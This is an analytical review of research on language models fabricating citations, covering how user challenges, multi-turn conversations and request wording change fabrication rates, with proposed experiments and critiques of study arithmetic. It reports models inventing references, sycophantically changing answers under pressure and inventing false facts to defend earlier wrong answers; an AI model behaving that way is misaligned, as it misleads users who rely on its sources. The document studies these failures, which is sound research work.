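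A challenge could improve a model's references. *TRUTH DECAY* (2025), a study of sycophancy over several turns, found that models changed their answers far more often when the first answer was wrong (about 50% by the fourth turn) than when it was right (about 10%). If the same holds for citations, a challenge will make models drop more false references than real ones.

The fabrication rate after a challenge then depends on what, if anything, replaces the changed references. Suppose a model gives 100 references, 40 of them false, and a challenge makes it change half of the false ones and a tenth of the real ones. The model changes 26 references, 20 false and 6 real. If it withdraws them without replacement, 20 of the remaining 74 are false, and the citation-level rate falls from 40% to 27%. If it replaces all 26 and 40% of the new references are false, the rate still falls, to about 30%. The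 rate rises only if more than 77% of the replacements are false. That could happen if the model has already cited the relevant works it knows, but we can't tell from the experiments on changed answers how often it does.

Models sometimes withdraw a challenged answer, as in the iPad conversation. In an exchange published by The Scholarly Kitchen (2023), ChatGPT also admitted that it had fabricated a study about tweets and citations, and apologised.

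Users can also pressure a model that has rightly declined to answer. In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) test whether a model maintains a correct answer or an abstention when later messages suggest something incorrect. With citations, the equivalent is a model that says "I know of no such study" and a user who replies "There must be one." Experiments in which the user challenges only answers that already contain a source would miss fabrications that arise this way.

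### An experiment that would settle the matter

To separate criticism from the demand for proof, an experimenter can vary each independently. Every conversation starts with the same question about naps and the same supplied answer, that a nap improves recall by 15%. The user then sends one of four messages:

| | No source request | Source request |
|---|---|---|
| **No criticism** | "Thanks, I had been wondering about that." | "Thanks, I had been wondering about that. Which studies show this?" |
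| **Criticism** | "I think you made that figure up." | "I think you made that figure up. Which studies show this?" |

After the model replies, every user asks the same final question: "Please name two published studies on naps and memory in older people, or say if you know of none." The experimenter counts the fabricated citations in the answer to that question, and separately records how many citations the model gave and how often it abstained. Messages that request a source are longer, but the experimenter compares criticism with no criticism only within a column, where both messages have the same number of words.

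Suppose the answer-level rates in the top row are 30% without a source request and 35% with one, and those in the bottom row are 32% and 47%. Criticism then raises the rate by 2 points when the user has not asked for sources and by 12 points when the user has. The interaction is the difference between these two effects, 10 points, and would suggest that criticism matters mainly when the user also asks for sources. An experiment that compared only "Thanks" with the combined message would have found a 17-point rise, with no way to divide it between the two causes.

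When asked for a source, the model will often cite something in its middle reply, before the final question, and may then repeat its own errors, a problem that Fan and colleagues also describe. The experiment is therefore worth running twice, once with the model's own middle replies and once with a fixed reply that contains no citations. The experimenter should also use many topics and make the supplied first answer true in half of them, because *TRUTH DECAY* suggests that models respond differently when the challenged answer is wrong.

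The number of conversations depends on how small an effect the experimenter wants to detect. To compare two groups with true rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, each group needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

conversations. The value 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% in a two-sided test, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. For a rise from 30% to 40%, *n* is about 353. In the four-group design, the two groups with criticism can be pooled and compared with the two without it, so about 177 conversations per group are enough to detect an average effect of this size.

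Detecting a ten-point interaction takes many more conversations, because the estimate combines the random error of all four groups. With the rates in the example, each group needs about 710 conversations, twice as many as in the simple comparison, or about 2,840 per model. This is feasible, because the Arizona team collected 5,000 replies per model in its repetition experiment alone.

Models that rarely fabricate citations are harder to study because detecting a rise in the fabrication rate from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300 conversations in each of two groups. Obscure topics are a better place to start, since fabrication is more common on them. Repeated conversations about one topic add less information than conversations about new topics. Running every topic in all four conditions helps because an obscure topic then raises the fabrication rate in all four.

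Errors in checking further increase the number of conversations needed. Suppose each answer contains one reference, and a checker catches 90% of fabricated references but also flags 15% of real ones. True fabrication rates of 30% and 40% would then appear as 37.5% and 45%. The measured difference shrinks from 10 points to 7.5, so the simple comparison needs about 670 conversations per group instead of 353. This assumes that the checker errs equally often in both groups, which the experimenter can test by having people check a sample from each without knowing which messages the user sent.

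An experiment that measures two fabrication rates and abstentions across several models makes many comparisons, some of which may show an effect by chance. In a study of citation cues, Naboulsi addressed a similar problem by registering the hypotheses, exclusion rules and correction for multiple comparisons before querying any model. An experiment on challenges would also need to name its main outcome in advance, because criticism could raise the share of citations that are fabricated while making the model abstain so often that fewer answers contain a fabricated citation.

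## Experiments that follow citations over several turns

Models may fabricate more citations as a conversation goes on, even if the user never challenges them. If so, a researcher who compares the number of false references before and after a challenge will wrongly attribute this increase to the challenge. Conversations in which the user asks one question after another without challenging the answers therefore provide a baseline.

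Two studies count false references in conversations with several turns. The larger one found more errors in later turns on most subjects, but the extra errors may not be fabricated references. The smaller one has serious flaws. The usual explanation for why errors would increase is that models build on their own mistakes, but the evidence for this comes mainly from experiments that did not involve citations.

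### Three turns with citations required

HalluHard, a test by Fan and colleagues, starts from 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, medical guidelines and research, and 200 on programming. The research questions come from abstracts of papers published up to 2023. Half of these papers have 5 to 30 citations, and half have more than 1,000. After the tested model answers, a second language model plays the user, reading the conversation and writing a natural follow-up question. The tested model answers two such follow-ups, for three turns in total. Outside programming, every user message ends with an instruction to cite sources in the text, so the demand for sources stays constant.

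The team used a model with web search to judge up to five claims from each answer, along with their references. For each model, 100 conversations per subject gave at most 1,500 claims. Because of the five-claim limit, an answer with many references counts no more than one with five. The result is closer to a citation-level rate than to an answer-level rate.

On legal, research and medical questions, the share of failed claims rose in later turns. The team charts the rate at each turn but doesn't give the figures in the text. Without web search, the average failure rate over all three turns on legal questions ranged from 33.5% for GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode to 77.3% for GPT-5-nano. On research questions, the same two models failed at rates of 75.3% and 96.9%, so the weaker models had little room to get worse.

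Wrong content could account for this whole rise, because the rate combines it with wrong references and content failures are far more common. The rise therefore doesn't establish that the models fabricated more references. The team reports reference failures separately for research questions, but only as averages over the three turns.

A reference can also fail the judge's check without being fabricated under the definition used here. The judge's instructions for legal cases require every detail of a citation to match and count ambiguous citations as failures. In one disagreement with human annotators, the judge rejected a real 1992 article because the model had given its last page as 644 instead of 645. In another, it rejected a real federal court decision because it could not confirm the volume and page number.

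The judge's labels matched human labels fairly well. Two postgraduate students labelled more than 120 claims from 10 answers to research questions. They agreed with each other on 93.5% of references and 92.5% of content, and the judge matched their agreed labels on 97.0% and 87.9%. In a second check, a human reviewed 100 of the judge's verdicts on legal claims and accepted 94% of the reference verdicts and 86% of the content verdicts. The reviewer started from the judge's verdicts, which may have made agreement more likely.

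Neither check tests whether the judge's accuracy changes from turn to turn, which matters more for measuring a trend than its average accuracy. If later answers cite sources that are harder to find online, the measured fabrication rate may rise even though the models are as reliable as before.

### Repeated references and new ones

Fan and colleagues suggest that models condition on their own earlier mistakes, because the same wrong references often came back. For research questions, they counted how many incorrect references from the first turn reappeared in later turns:

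| Model | Incorrect references in first turn | Repeated later | Share repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 299 | 16 | 5.4% |
| GPT-5, reasoning | 223 | 21 | 9.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 166 | 34 | 20.5% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 152 | 19 | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 256 | 10 | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 331 | 21 | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 433 | 16 | 3.7% |

Across the seven models, 137 of 1,860 incorrect references (7.4%) reappeared in later turns, so most later errors were probably new. If each later turn contained as many incorrect references as the first, and every repeated reference appeared in both later turns, repeats would make up about 20% of the later errors for GPT-5.2 and 4% for Claude Opus 4.5.

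The true share of repeats may be higher. In the two students' check, 10 answers contained 128 claims, or about 13 each, but the main test sampled only five per answer. Fan and colleagues do not say which claims the counts cover, but if they looked for repeats only among the sampled claims, they will have missed many.

The answer also bears on whether reference failures rose. The main sample contained at most 500 first-turn research claims per model. If the 256 incorrect references from Claude Opus 4.5 come from that sample, at least 51% of its first-turn claims had a failed reference, compared with an average of 38.6% over all three turns. For GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode, the figures would be at least 30% and 28.1%. Reference failures would then have become less common after the first turn, while the combined failure rate went up. If the counts cover a larger set of claims, this comparison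 doesn't hold. HalluHard therefore doesn't establish whether reference failures became more or less common.

Repetition alone also does not show that the earlier answer caused the later error. A follow-up on the same topic often calls for the same sources, real or false. The team gives no figure for how often correct references reappear. If they reappear about as often as incorrect ones, models are not especially prone to repeating errors. A model may also associate a topic with a false title so strongly that it would produce the title again in a new chat. An experimenter can test this by asking the follow-up with and without the earlier answer in the context. In the example from Huang and colleagues, the model no longer gave the wrong authors when its earlier replies were not in the context.

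Later questions may simply be harder. The model that wrote the legal follow-ups had instructions to be specific and to focus on precedents, cases or principles. More specific questions often concern more obscure material, on which models make more mistakes. Fan and colleagues found some support for this in a separate test of 350 short questions. Models gave false answers more often about little-known papers and artworks than about ones the team had made up, and were more likely to abstain on the made-up ones. The team suggests that models have seen some trace of little-known works in training, so a guess has some chance of being right.

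In the programming conversations, by contrast, errors became less frequent in later turns. Fan and colleagues explain that these conversations began with broad tasks, such as building a program, and narrowed to fixing one function, which gave the models less opportunity to invent things. The judge in the programming test looked for nonexistent packages and functions or mistakes in using real ones, not fabricated citations, and scored each answer as a whole. Still, if a change in the questions can lower the error rate in programming, it could also raise the rate in law or medicine. In that case, both trends could occur without models building on their own errors.

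A follow-up question can build on an error in an earlier answer. Suppose the model's first answer in the nap conversation cites the invented 2017 article. A user who believes the article is real may ask what it found in people over 75, and the model must then either correct the error or invent a result. The second model in HalluHard wrote its questions from the conversation so far, so it could have produced questions like this. This is realistic, because people ask such questions too, but it means that each tested model received different follow-ups, and a model with more errors in its first answer may have received more misleading ones.

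The newest models tested in HalluHard date from December 2025. Later models may make far fewer errors that they could build on in later turns. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 invented no statutes in *NitiBench+*.

### Five turns with five different tasks

Seetha Ram (2025), in *Citation Drift*, asks whether references change, disappear or become false during a conversation. The study used four of Meta's Llama models and 12 short paragraphs containing 36 citations to real scientific works. Many of the works are famous, including the papers that introduced the image-recognition system ResNet and the protein-structure program AlphaFold. Each conversation had the same five requests:

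1. Summarise the paragraph and list its central references.
2. Explain how each cited work supports the claims.
3. Rewrite the paragraph for graduate students.
4. Explain it to a 12-year-old.
5. Add three related papers and integrate them.

Every request also included an instruction to list references with title, authors, year, venue and permanent identifier. As in HalluHard, the demand for sources stayed the same throughout, and the user never criticised the model's answers.

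Seetha Ram measured the fabrication rate as the share of all citations that were invented or incorrect. The other measures describe change. Stability compares the set of references in one answer, *A*, with the set in the next, *B*, and divides the number of references they share by the number of different references in both:

stability = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|.

If the first answer cites works 1, 2 and 3 and the second cites 2, 3 and 4, they share two of the four works, so stability is 0.5. The drift rate is the fraction of the four works that appear in only one answer, here also 0.5. Drift entropy measures how unpredictable the changes are, and willingness to cite measures whether an answer contains any citation. Stability does not measure accuracy, because a model that repeats the same invented paper five times is perfectly stable.

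Every work in the two answers appears either in both or in only one, so stability and drift must add up to one. Seetha Ram states this in the appendix. The reported averages do not satisfy it:

| Model | Fabrication rate | Stability | Reported drift | Drift implied by stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 29.3% | 0.057 | 0.104 | 0.943 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 37.7% | 0.481 | 0.197 | 0.519 |
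| Llama 3.3 8B | 76.2% | 0.000 | 0.239 | 1.000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 85.6% | 0.000 | 0.232 | 1.000 |

Answers without references could explain why the sums are below one. If two consecutive answers cite nothing, both formulas divide zero by zero, and a program might record zero for each. Averaging alone cannot cause the discrepancy, because two quantities that add up to one in every case also do so on average. If recorded zeros are the cause, most pairs of answers from three of the four models contained no recognised references, and the fabrication rates for those models are based on few citations. Seetha Ram does not say how the analysis treated such pairs.

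A stability of exactly zero is also suspicious. It implies that two models never repeated a recognised reference from one answer to the next, even when rewriting the same paragraph. The program that extracted citations accepted several formats, including permanent identifiers, web addresses and author–year pairs, so it may have counted one work cited in two formats as two works.

The study is also smaller than its abstract suggests. The abstract reports 240 conversations, but testing 4 models on 12 paragraphs each gives 48 conversations, which at 5 turns each produce 240 answers. Each model had only 12 conversations, and the answers within a conversation are not independent.

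The fabrication rate is least reliable for the fifth request, which asks for papers that are not in the original paragraph. This gives the model an opportunity to invent papers, but it also makes the citations harder to check. Seetha Ram describes checking citations against the 36 known works and leaves live checks of identifiers to future work. If the program counted every other citation as fabricated, it would have recorded three errors for a model that suggested three real and relevant papers outside that set.

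Even if the program checked these papers correctly, the fixed order of the requests prevents a comparison between turns. A rise at the fourth request could come from the length of the conversation or from the difficulty of giving formal references to a 12-year-old. An experimenter could separate these explanations by varying the order and asking some models for three related papers in the first message. The range of 29% to 86% describes four models on a particular set of tasks and does not show that a longer conversation increased fabrication.

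### Defending an earlier mistake

The idea that a model builds on its own errors is older than both studies. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked whether a model makes false statements only because it lacks knowledge, or also to support something it has already said. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now long out of date, on three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions.

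The first set of questions asked whether a number was prime, and all the numbers were prime. The second asked whether any US senator had both represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and no senator had. The third listed 12 flights among 14 cities and asked whether a series of flights connected two of them, but no such series existed. To justify a wrong answer, a model would need to make a false claim, such as naming an incorrect factor, a senator who didn't meet both conditions, or a flight that wasn't listed.

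GPT-3.5 answered 39.9% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 only 16.6%. Both nearly always answered "Yes" or "No" before explaining. GPT-4, for example, stated that 9,677 was not prime because it equalled 13 × 745. The researchers then asked about the supporting claim in a new session, in this case whether 9,677 was divisible by 13. GPT-3.5 rejected 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%.

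This can happen because each piece of text a model produces becomes part of what it reads before producing the next. The questions about primes and flights require several steps of reasoning, but the model answered before carrying out any of them. Once it had answered "No" when asked whether a number was prime, explaining why the number was prime would have contradicted that answer, so the model produced factors instead.

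Asking the models to work step by step before answering removed all errors on the senator questions and reduced them to at most 10% for primes and 30% for flights. Snowballing still occurred: when GPT-4 got the answer wrong, its reasoning nearly always contained an error that had led to further false statements. Choosing words more randomly had little effect.

In the test of separate recognition, the researchers checked only false claims, so a model inclined to answer "no" would have done well without knowing anything. That inclination can't fully explain the models' results, however, because the same models had just answered "yes" incorrectly to many questions about senators and flights.

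Zhang and colleagues studied errors within a single answer and did not measure citations. Their senator questions come closest to a request for sources. Asked about New Hampshire and the University of Pennsylvania, GPT-4 supported its "yes" by combining a real name with a false detail. It named John P. Hale, who was a senator from New Hampshire but had attended Bowdoin College. In the nap conversation, snowballing would mean that the model invents the 2017 article because it has already stated the figure of 15%, and that it would reject the article if asked about it in a new chat.

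### Copying errors across turns

Earlier wrong answers might also lead a model to give more, even if it doesn't defend them, because language models learn to continue text in the style in which it began. A preregistered experiment tested this on a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5. Each question offered two words, one obviously wrong, such as whether apples are red or blue. Before the final question, the experimenter inserted between zero and ten false answers to other questions, as though the model had given them.

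With most system prompts, one or two false answers made little difference. From the third onwards, the error rate rose steadily, reaching about 70% after ten false answers. When the system prompt told the model to match the accuracy of its previous answers, the rate passed 90% after four. These are the results after the experimenter corrected a serious bug in an earlier version. Calling the model superintelligent in the system prompt had no detectable effect.

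This cascade of errors did not involve citations either, and the effect is probably weaker in ordinary conversation. After ten consecutive choices of the obviously wrong word, a model can reasonably treat choosing the wrong word as the task. False references provide no such cue, because they look like real ones and usually appear among them. The experimenter also inserted all the errors, so it is unclear how often GPT-3.5 would have started a cascade by itself.

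Fan and colleagues cite *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) for their explanation. In that study, models looked up values and kept a running total over many turns. According to a summary in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), errors in the history caused further errors regardless of model size, an effect called self-conditioning. Prompting the models to check their own work did not fully remove the effect, but it disappeared when they reasoned before answering.

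If repeated references came from the same process as errors in a running total, reasoning should reduce them. In HalluHard, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek repeated fewer references with reasoning, but GPT-5 repeated more. The numbers are small, so this evidence is weak, but it gives little reason to assume that findings about running totals also apply to references.

### Does one wrong answer make the next more likely?

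Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, measured how strongly behaviour persists from one answer to the next in three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and GPT-OSS 20B). They built each conversation from an existing collection of questions, ordered so that each question resembled the one before. They generated 100 conversations for each model and collection and labelled every answer for one of three behaviours: hallucination, refusal or sycophancy. The study counted a wrong answer to a short trivia question as a hallucination and did not measure citations.

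The researchers treated each conversation as a Markov chain, a process in which the chance of each state depends only on the state before it. There are two states, behaviour present (+) and behaviour absent (−). For each pair of neighbouring answers, they counted how often the model stayed in its state, and added the two probabilities of staying:

trace = P(+ | +) + P(− | −).

If the previous answer makes no difference, the trace is 1. Since P(− | −) equals 1 − P(+ | −), the excess over 1 is simply P(+ | +) − P(+ | −), which is how much more likely the behaviour is after an answer that showed it than after one that did not. The averages for the three models, with the last column calculated from P(− | −), were:

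| Behaviour and question set | Trace | Rate after an answer with the behaviour | Rate after an answer without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, Natural Questions | 1.13 | 74% | 62% |
| Hallucination, TriviaQA | 1.12 | 44% | 32% |
| Refusal, SORRY-Bench | 1.57 | 90% | 33% |
| Refusal, Do-Not-Answer | 1.59 | 89% | 30% |
| Sycophancy, user suggests the right answer | 1.33 | 55% | 23% |
| Sycophancy, user suggests a wrong answer | 1.14 | 25% | 11% |

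Hallucination persisted least. A wrong answer to a trivia question was about 12 percentage points more likely after another wrong answer than after a right one. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the difference was 2 to 14 points on the same two collections (traces between 1.02 and 1.14). The most recent answer had the most influence, but answers two and three turns back still had some.

However, the researchers deliberately placed similar questions next to each other. A model that is unreliable on cricket will get several cricket questions wrong in a row even if its earlier answers have no effect on later ones. When the researchers shuffled the questions so that neighbours were unrelated, most of the persistence disappeared. They conclude that carryover depends on a coherent conversation, but shuffling would also have reduced the persistence if the errors had clustered by topic.

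Another of their tests addresses this problem more directly. Using only Llama 3.1, they compared answers to the same question when the previous answer had shown the behaviour and when it had not. The probability of repeating the behaviour and the probability of continuing to avoid it added up to about 1.03 for both trivia collections. This means a previous wrong answer raised the chance of another by about 3 percentage points, compared with 12 in the main analysis. The two figures come from different sets of models and questions, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much of the 12-point rise came from similar questions. The smaller rise does suggest that a single wrong answer has little effect on the next.

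Each layer of a language model represents text as a vector, a long list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. In the second part of the study, the researchers recorded this vector at the start of each answer, at a layer 85% of the way through the model. For each behaviour, they averaged the vectors for answers that showed it and for answers that did not, then measured the angle between the two averages. The angle was 6 to 14 degrees for hallucination and 34 to 67 degrees for refusal.

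When a model switched from one state to the other, the arrow usually turned by less than the full angle, which the researchers read as a trace of the earlier state. For hallucination, it turned about 50% to 70% of the way on average. Across the 18 combinations of model and question set, a larger full angle went with a stronger trace (a rank correlation of 0.78). They argue from this that the gap between the states forms a "geometric trap" that keeps a model behaving as it did before.

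The measurements don't fully support the name. The correlation is across all three behaviours, and much of it arises because refusal scores high on both measures and hallucination scores low on both, so it does little to explain why one hallucination follows another. When the researchers shuffled the questions, the angles stayed about the same but the persistence faded, so a large angle alone is not enough to keep a model in its previous state.

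The trace is useful for working out how much carryover could raise the fabrication rate over a conversation. Let *a* be the chance that an answer contains a fabricated citation if the previous answer contained none, and let *d* be the increase in that chance if the previous answer did contain one. If the rate at one turn is *r*, the rate at the next is

*a* + *d* × *r*.

Suppose *a* and the rate at the first turn are both 30%. With the 12-point increase from the main analysis, the rate rises to 33.6% at the second turn and 34.0% at the third, then levels off at *a* / (1 − *d*), or about 34.1%. With the 3-point increase from the test that held the question fixed, it never reaches 31%. Carryover this small would be hard to notice in three turns. A larger rise would suggest that the later questions were harder or that fabricated references carry over more strongly than trivia errors do.

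To test whether references do carry over more strongly, an experimenter could supply the first answer in two versions, identical except that one cites a real study and the other an invented one. The same follow-up question, mentioning neither study, would come after both. The experimenter would count only new fabricated citations in the second answer, to avoid mistaking a copied reference for a greater tendency to invent.

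## How the wording of a single request changes the rate

A challenge often includes a request for sources, and that request may raise the fabrication rate even if the criticism has no effect. Some researchers measure the request's effect separately by sending a model a single message, with no criticism or earlier conversation, and changing only the wording of the request.

### A demand for two citations

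Naboulsi ran the most careful of these experiments, asking twelve publicly downloadable models 900 questions about US federal case law, academic research and medicine. The questions fell into three groups of 300. In the first, a well-known source existed, such as an academic paper with at least 1,000 citations. In the second, the source existed, but only 2 to 49 later works had cited it. In the third, the requested source didn't exist, and the honest answer was to say so. To build this third group, Naboulsi searched four indexes and discarded any topic that closely resembled the title of a real work.

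The twelve models belonged to three families. Each family contributed a base model and three versions from successive stages of post-training. Every model answered every question under four prompts, which gave 43,200 answers:

- The first prompt was the bare question.
- The second added a request for "at least two academic citations" with authors, year, title and venue.
- The third added a request for a thorough answer of at least three paragraphs and did not mention sources.
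- The fourth told the model to admit uncertainty instead of guessing, which lowered the rate.

Naboulsi measured the answer-level rate, counting an answer without citations as clean. In the nine post-trained models, the rate rose from 34.2% when the prompt contained only the question to 73.7% when it also asked for citations. These figures are estimates from a statistical model that weights the three groups of questions equally. The raw rates were 39.5% and 68.9%.

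In the three base models, the rate fell from 9.0% to 0.8%, but they had mostly stopped citing anything.

The bare question may already have invited a citation. About two thirds of the answers to it contained one, and Naboulsi describes the questions about existing works as asking for citations, although the paper doesn't print any of them. The experiment may therefore compare a mild demand with an explicit one. Adding a demand for two sources could have a larger effect when the question doesn't ask for any, such as whether naps help memory.

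Across all twelve models, the rate rose most on legal questions, from 17.9% to 53.7%, compared with 38.7% to 48.4% on academic questions and 43.5% to 54.5% on medical ones. When asked for citations, the models gave 1.94 per legal answer and fewer than 1.3 per answer in the other two fields. About 9% of the legal citations were unverifiable, compared with almost none elsewhere. Naboulsi did not count these as fabricated, so the low starting rate for law may leave out some fabricated cases. Counting every unverifiable citation as fabricated hardly changed the overall result.

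### Where the demand matters most

Naboulsi's published coefficients also show how the effect varies with the kind of question. The odds of fabrication are the chance that an answer contains a fabricated citation divided by the chance that it doesn't. For post-trained models, the coefficients imply that each request multiplied the odds by these amounts, relative to the bare question:

| Kind of question | Request for two citations | Request for a longer answer |
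|---|---|---|
| Well-known source exists | 10.5 | 0.9 |
| Obscure source exists | 6.2 | 1.3 |
| No source exists | 2.4 | 3.4 |

Demanding citations increased fabrication most on questions with a famous source, possibly because a model can name the famous work but invents a second citation to meet the demand. When no source existed, the models often fabricated one even without the demand, so the rate had less room to rise.

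These results suggest that asking for sources can add false references to otherwise sound answers, and not only on obscure topics.

### Separating citations from length

The request for a longer answer serves as a control, because a demand for citations might raise the rate simply by making answers longer, which leaves more room for references. For post-trained models, the answer-level rate was 45.5% with the request for length and 73.8% with the request for citations, a gap of 28.4 points before rounding. The second figure is 73.8% rather than 73.7% because this comparison weights the questions slightly differently. Most of the effect therefore came from asking for citations.

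In Naboulsi's preregistered analysis, the gap was only 12.6 points. That analysis used a program to look up each citation in the indexes and accepted every citation the program labelled real. A hand-check of 20 such citations then found that 8 were fabricated, so Naboulsi had a language model with web search re-examine 6,852 citations. It classed 1,836 as fabricated. Naboulsi recorded this change before running the main analysis.

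The smaller figure is probably too low, because the program was most likely to miss a fabrication in the answers to the request for citations. The larger figure may be too high, because the second check covered only answers that had counted as clean, so its errors could only add fabrications. It changed 1,458 answers from clean to fabricated, and hand-checking suggests that about one in five of the judge's fabrication verdicts is wrong. The true gap may lie between the two figures. Even under the registered analysis, the 95% confidence interval starts at 10.8 points, so length alone is unlikely to explain the whole effect in these models.

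Answer length may explain more in other models. In a pilot with the same four prompts, Naboulsi found the reverse order in Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic. Asking for a longer answer multiplied the odds of fabrication by about 6.3, and asking for citations multiplied them by about 2.8. The main experiment shows the same reversal for questions with no real source. Researchers who study user challenges should therefore record answer length, since a user who objects may get a longer reply as well as more references.

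### More citations or less reliable ones?

The answer-level rate can rise simply because each answer contains more citations. Naboulsi examined this possibility in a second analysis with 15 models. The study had registered 23 models but run only 12, and Naboulsi later added three of the others: the assistant version of Llama 3.1 70B, and the base and assistant versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. The result for post-trained models was almost the same as before, and their rate rose from 35.2% to 74.9%.

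The base version of Qwen, however, behaved like an assistant. Its raw rate rose from 47.8% to 71.7% when the prompt asked for citations, while the rates of the other three base models fell to between 0% and 7.2%. Naboulsi doesn't know why, but the result shows that a developer's label of "base model" does not guarantee how a model will respond to a request.

Across the fifteen models, the request for citations raised the odds of fabrication 6.75 times as much in post-trained models as in base models. When Naboulsi held the number of citations constant, this ratio fell to 2.28, or to 1.48 under the registered analysis. Much of the difference is therefore associated with post-trained models giving more citations when asked. The adjusted ratio cannot cleanly separate the effect on the number of citations from the effect on their reliability, because the request itself changes the number of citations.

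A user who demands sources from one of these models is much more likely to receive an answer with a false reference. The paper does not report what share of citations are false for each prompt, so it is unclear whether each reference is less trustworthy than one the model would have given anyway.

The experiment has other limits. Naboulsi alone labelled all the citations used to validate the checking. The judge's drift towards harsher verdicts would distort the comparison if it had affected some prompts more than others. Naboulsi had the judge recheck 500 earlier citations and found no sign of this, but with only about 62 citations per prompt in each of the two periods compared, the test could have missed a moderate difference. The main experiment included no closed models, such as the leading versions of Claude, GPT or Gemini. Every answer was a reply to a single message, whereas in a conversation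 the same demand would follow an answer that the model may try to defend.

### Restricting which sources count

A source request can do more than ask for a number of references. A user who objects that a study is out of date and wants a newer one also limits the dates, while a user who asks for an overview of the research invites a longer list. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, tested such variations on four models. (This is a different team from the one that estimated the number of false references in published papers.) They wrote 144 research questions and sent each one under five prompting regimes, without web search:

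- **Baseline:** write one academic paragraph with exactly five citations.
- **Temporal:** do the same, but cite only works published within a given range of years. Every range ended in 2025, and the median range covered five years.
- **Survey:** summarise the research in three or four categories, with eight citations.
- **Non-disclosure:** write the baseline paragraph, but do not claim access to memorised training documents. Some companies give their writing assistants a rule like this.
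- **Combined:** follow all three restrictions, with eight citations.

The researchers compared each of the 17,443 resulting citations with records in Crossref and Semantic Scholar, another index of research. They scored each match by

*s* = 0.60*t* + 0.20*a* + 0.15*y* + 0.05*v*,

where *t*, *a*, *y* and *v* measure from 0 to 1 how well the title, authors, year and venue agree. A score of at least 0.85 counted as real and a score below 0.60 as fabricated. The team called everything in between unresolved. The table gives the citation-level share labelled real, followed by the share labelled fabricated. The remaining citations were unresolved.

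| Regime | Claude Sonnet | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 38.1% / 15.7% | 23.5% / 28.1% | 6.8% / 36.9% | 9.0% / 44.2% |
| Temporal | 11.9% / 34.7% | 1.9% / 45.1% | 1.1% / 39.4% | 1.4% / 45.5% |
| Survey | 47.5% / 16.1% | 20.3% / 30.2% | 3.8% / 43.6% | 2.0% / 54.7% |
| Non-disclosure | 34.9% / 16.5% | 17.5% / 31.7% | 4.5% / 39.8% | 7.8% / 41.0% |
| Combined | 10.6% / 35.9% | 0.5% / 45.2% | 0.8% / 38.6% | 0.1% / 50.7% |

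Of the three separate restrictions, the date range made citations the least reliable. Claude Sonnet's fabrication rate more than doubled, and almost none of GPT-4o's references could be confirmed. At most 2.6% of the models' citations fell outside the requested range, so checking only the dates would have revealed few problems. GPT-4o came out in 2024, so it could not have learned about papers from 2025, and any model has seen less discussion of recent papers than of older ones.

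Requesting more citations need not make each one less reliable. Under the survey prompt, which requested eight citations instead of five, Claude Sonnet's share of real citations rose and its share of fabricated ones hardly changed. The longer list would still have made each answer more likely to contain a fabrication. If the citations were independent, about 57% of baseline answers and 75% of survey answers would contain at least one. Under the same prompt, the two smaller models cited fewer real works and fabricated more. Zhao, Tang and Qian suggest that Claude Sonnet had learned about enough real papers to fill the longer list.

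### Why the unresolved citations matter

Between 36% and 61% of citations in each test were unresolved, more than enough to change the conclusions. A fabricated citation that pairs a real title with the wrong authors can score 0.80 and be classed as unresolved, and so can a citation of a real paper with a garbled title.

The researchers checked 35 unresolved citations by hand and found 16 fabricated and 4 real, but could not classify the other 15. If 16 in 35 of all unresolved citations are fabricated, Claude Sonnet's baseline fabrication rate is about 37% instead of 15.7%, and its rate with a date range is about 59% instead of 34.7%. The rate with a date range is still higher. However, this calculation applies the same proportion to every regime, and 35 citations are too few to show whether the proportion differs between them.

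Under the non-disclosure prompt, the models more often left out a paper's permanent identifier. Llama changed the most, with the share of its references that included an identifier falling by 11.4 points. References without identifiers are harder to confirm, so some real papers may have been counted as unresolved. GPT-4o's share of real citations fell from 23.5% to 17.5%, but part of that drop could reflect less complete references rather than more fabrication.

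A challenge could have a similar effect. If a model that has just been criticised gives only an author and a year, the checker will confirm fewer of its references even if they are as reliable as before. Experimenters can reduce this risk by specifying the reference format in the final request and reporting unresolved citations separately.

### Recent papers and famous ones

Naser found the same problem with recent work in ten other models. One prompt asked for the most important and influential papers on a topic, and another asked for the most significant advances from 2020 to 2025 and the key papers. By Naser's measure, 74.1% of the references to recent work were hallucinated, compared with 55.0% of those to "seminal" work. All ten models did worse on recent papers, by between 12 percentage points (GPT-5-mini) and 24 percentage points (Llama 4 Scout).

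The direction of the gap between recent and seminal papers is more reliable than its size. Naser counted citations that scored below 80 points as fabricated, but 58% of these scored between 65 and 79. A model with web search checked 75 citations from that range and found that 71 were real. When Naser lowered the threshold to 65, the ten models' overall fabrication rates ranged from 9.3% to 23.8%, instead of 11.4% to 56.8%. Naser does not report separate rates for recent and seminal papers at the lower threshold. If models make more small errors when citing real recent papers than real seminal ones, the true gap in fabrication would be smaller than 19 points.

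The overall rate of about 42% is below both 74.1% and 55.0%, so it can't be an average of the two. It may include other prompts in which the model chose papers from a list that Naser supplied, which would make fabrication much rarer.

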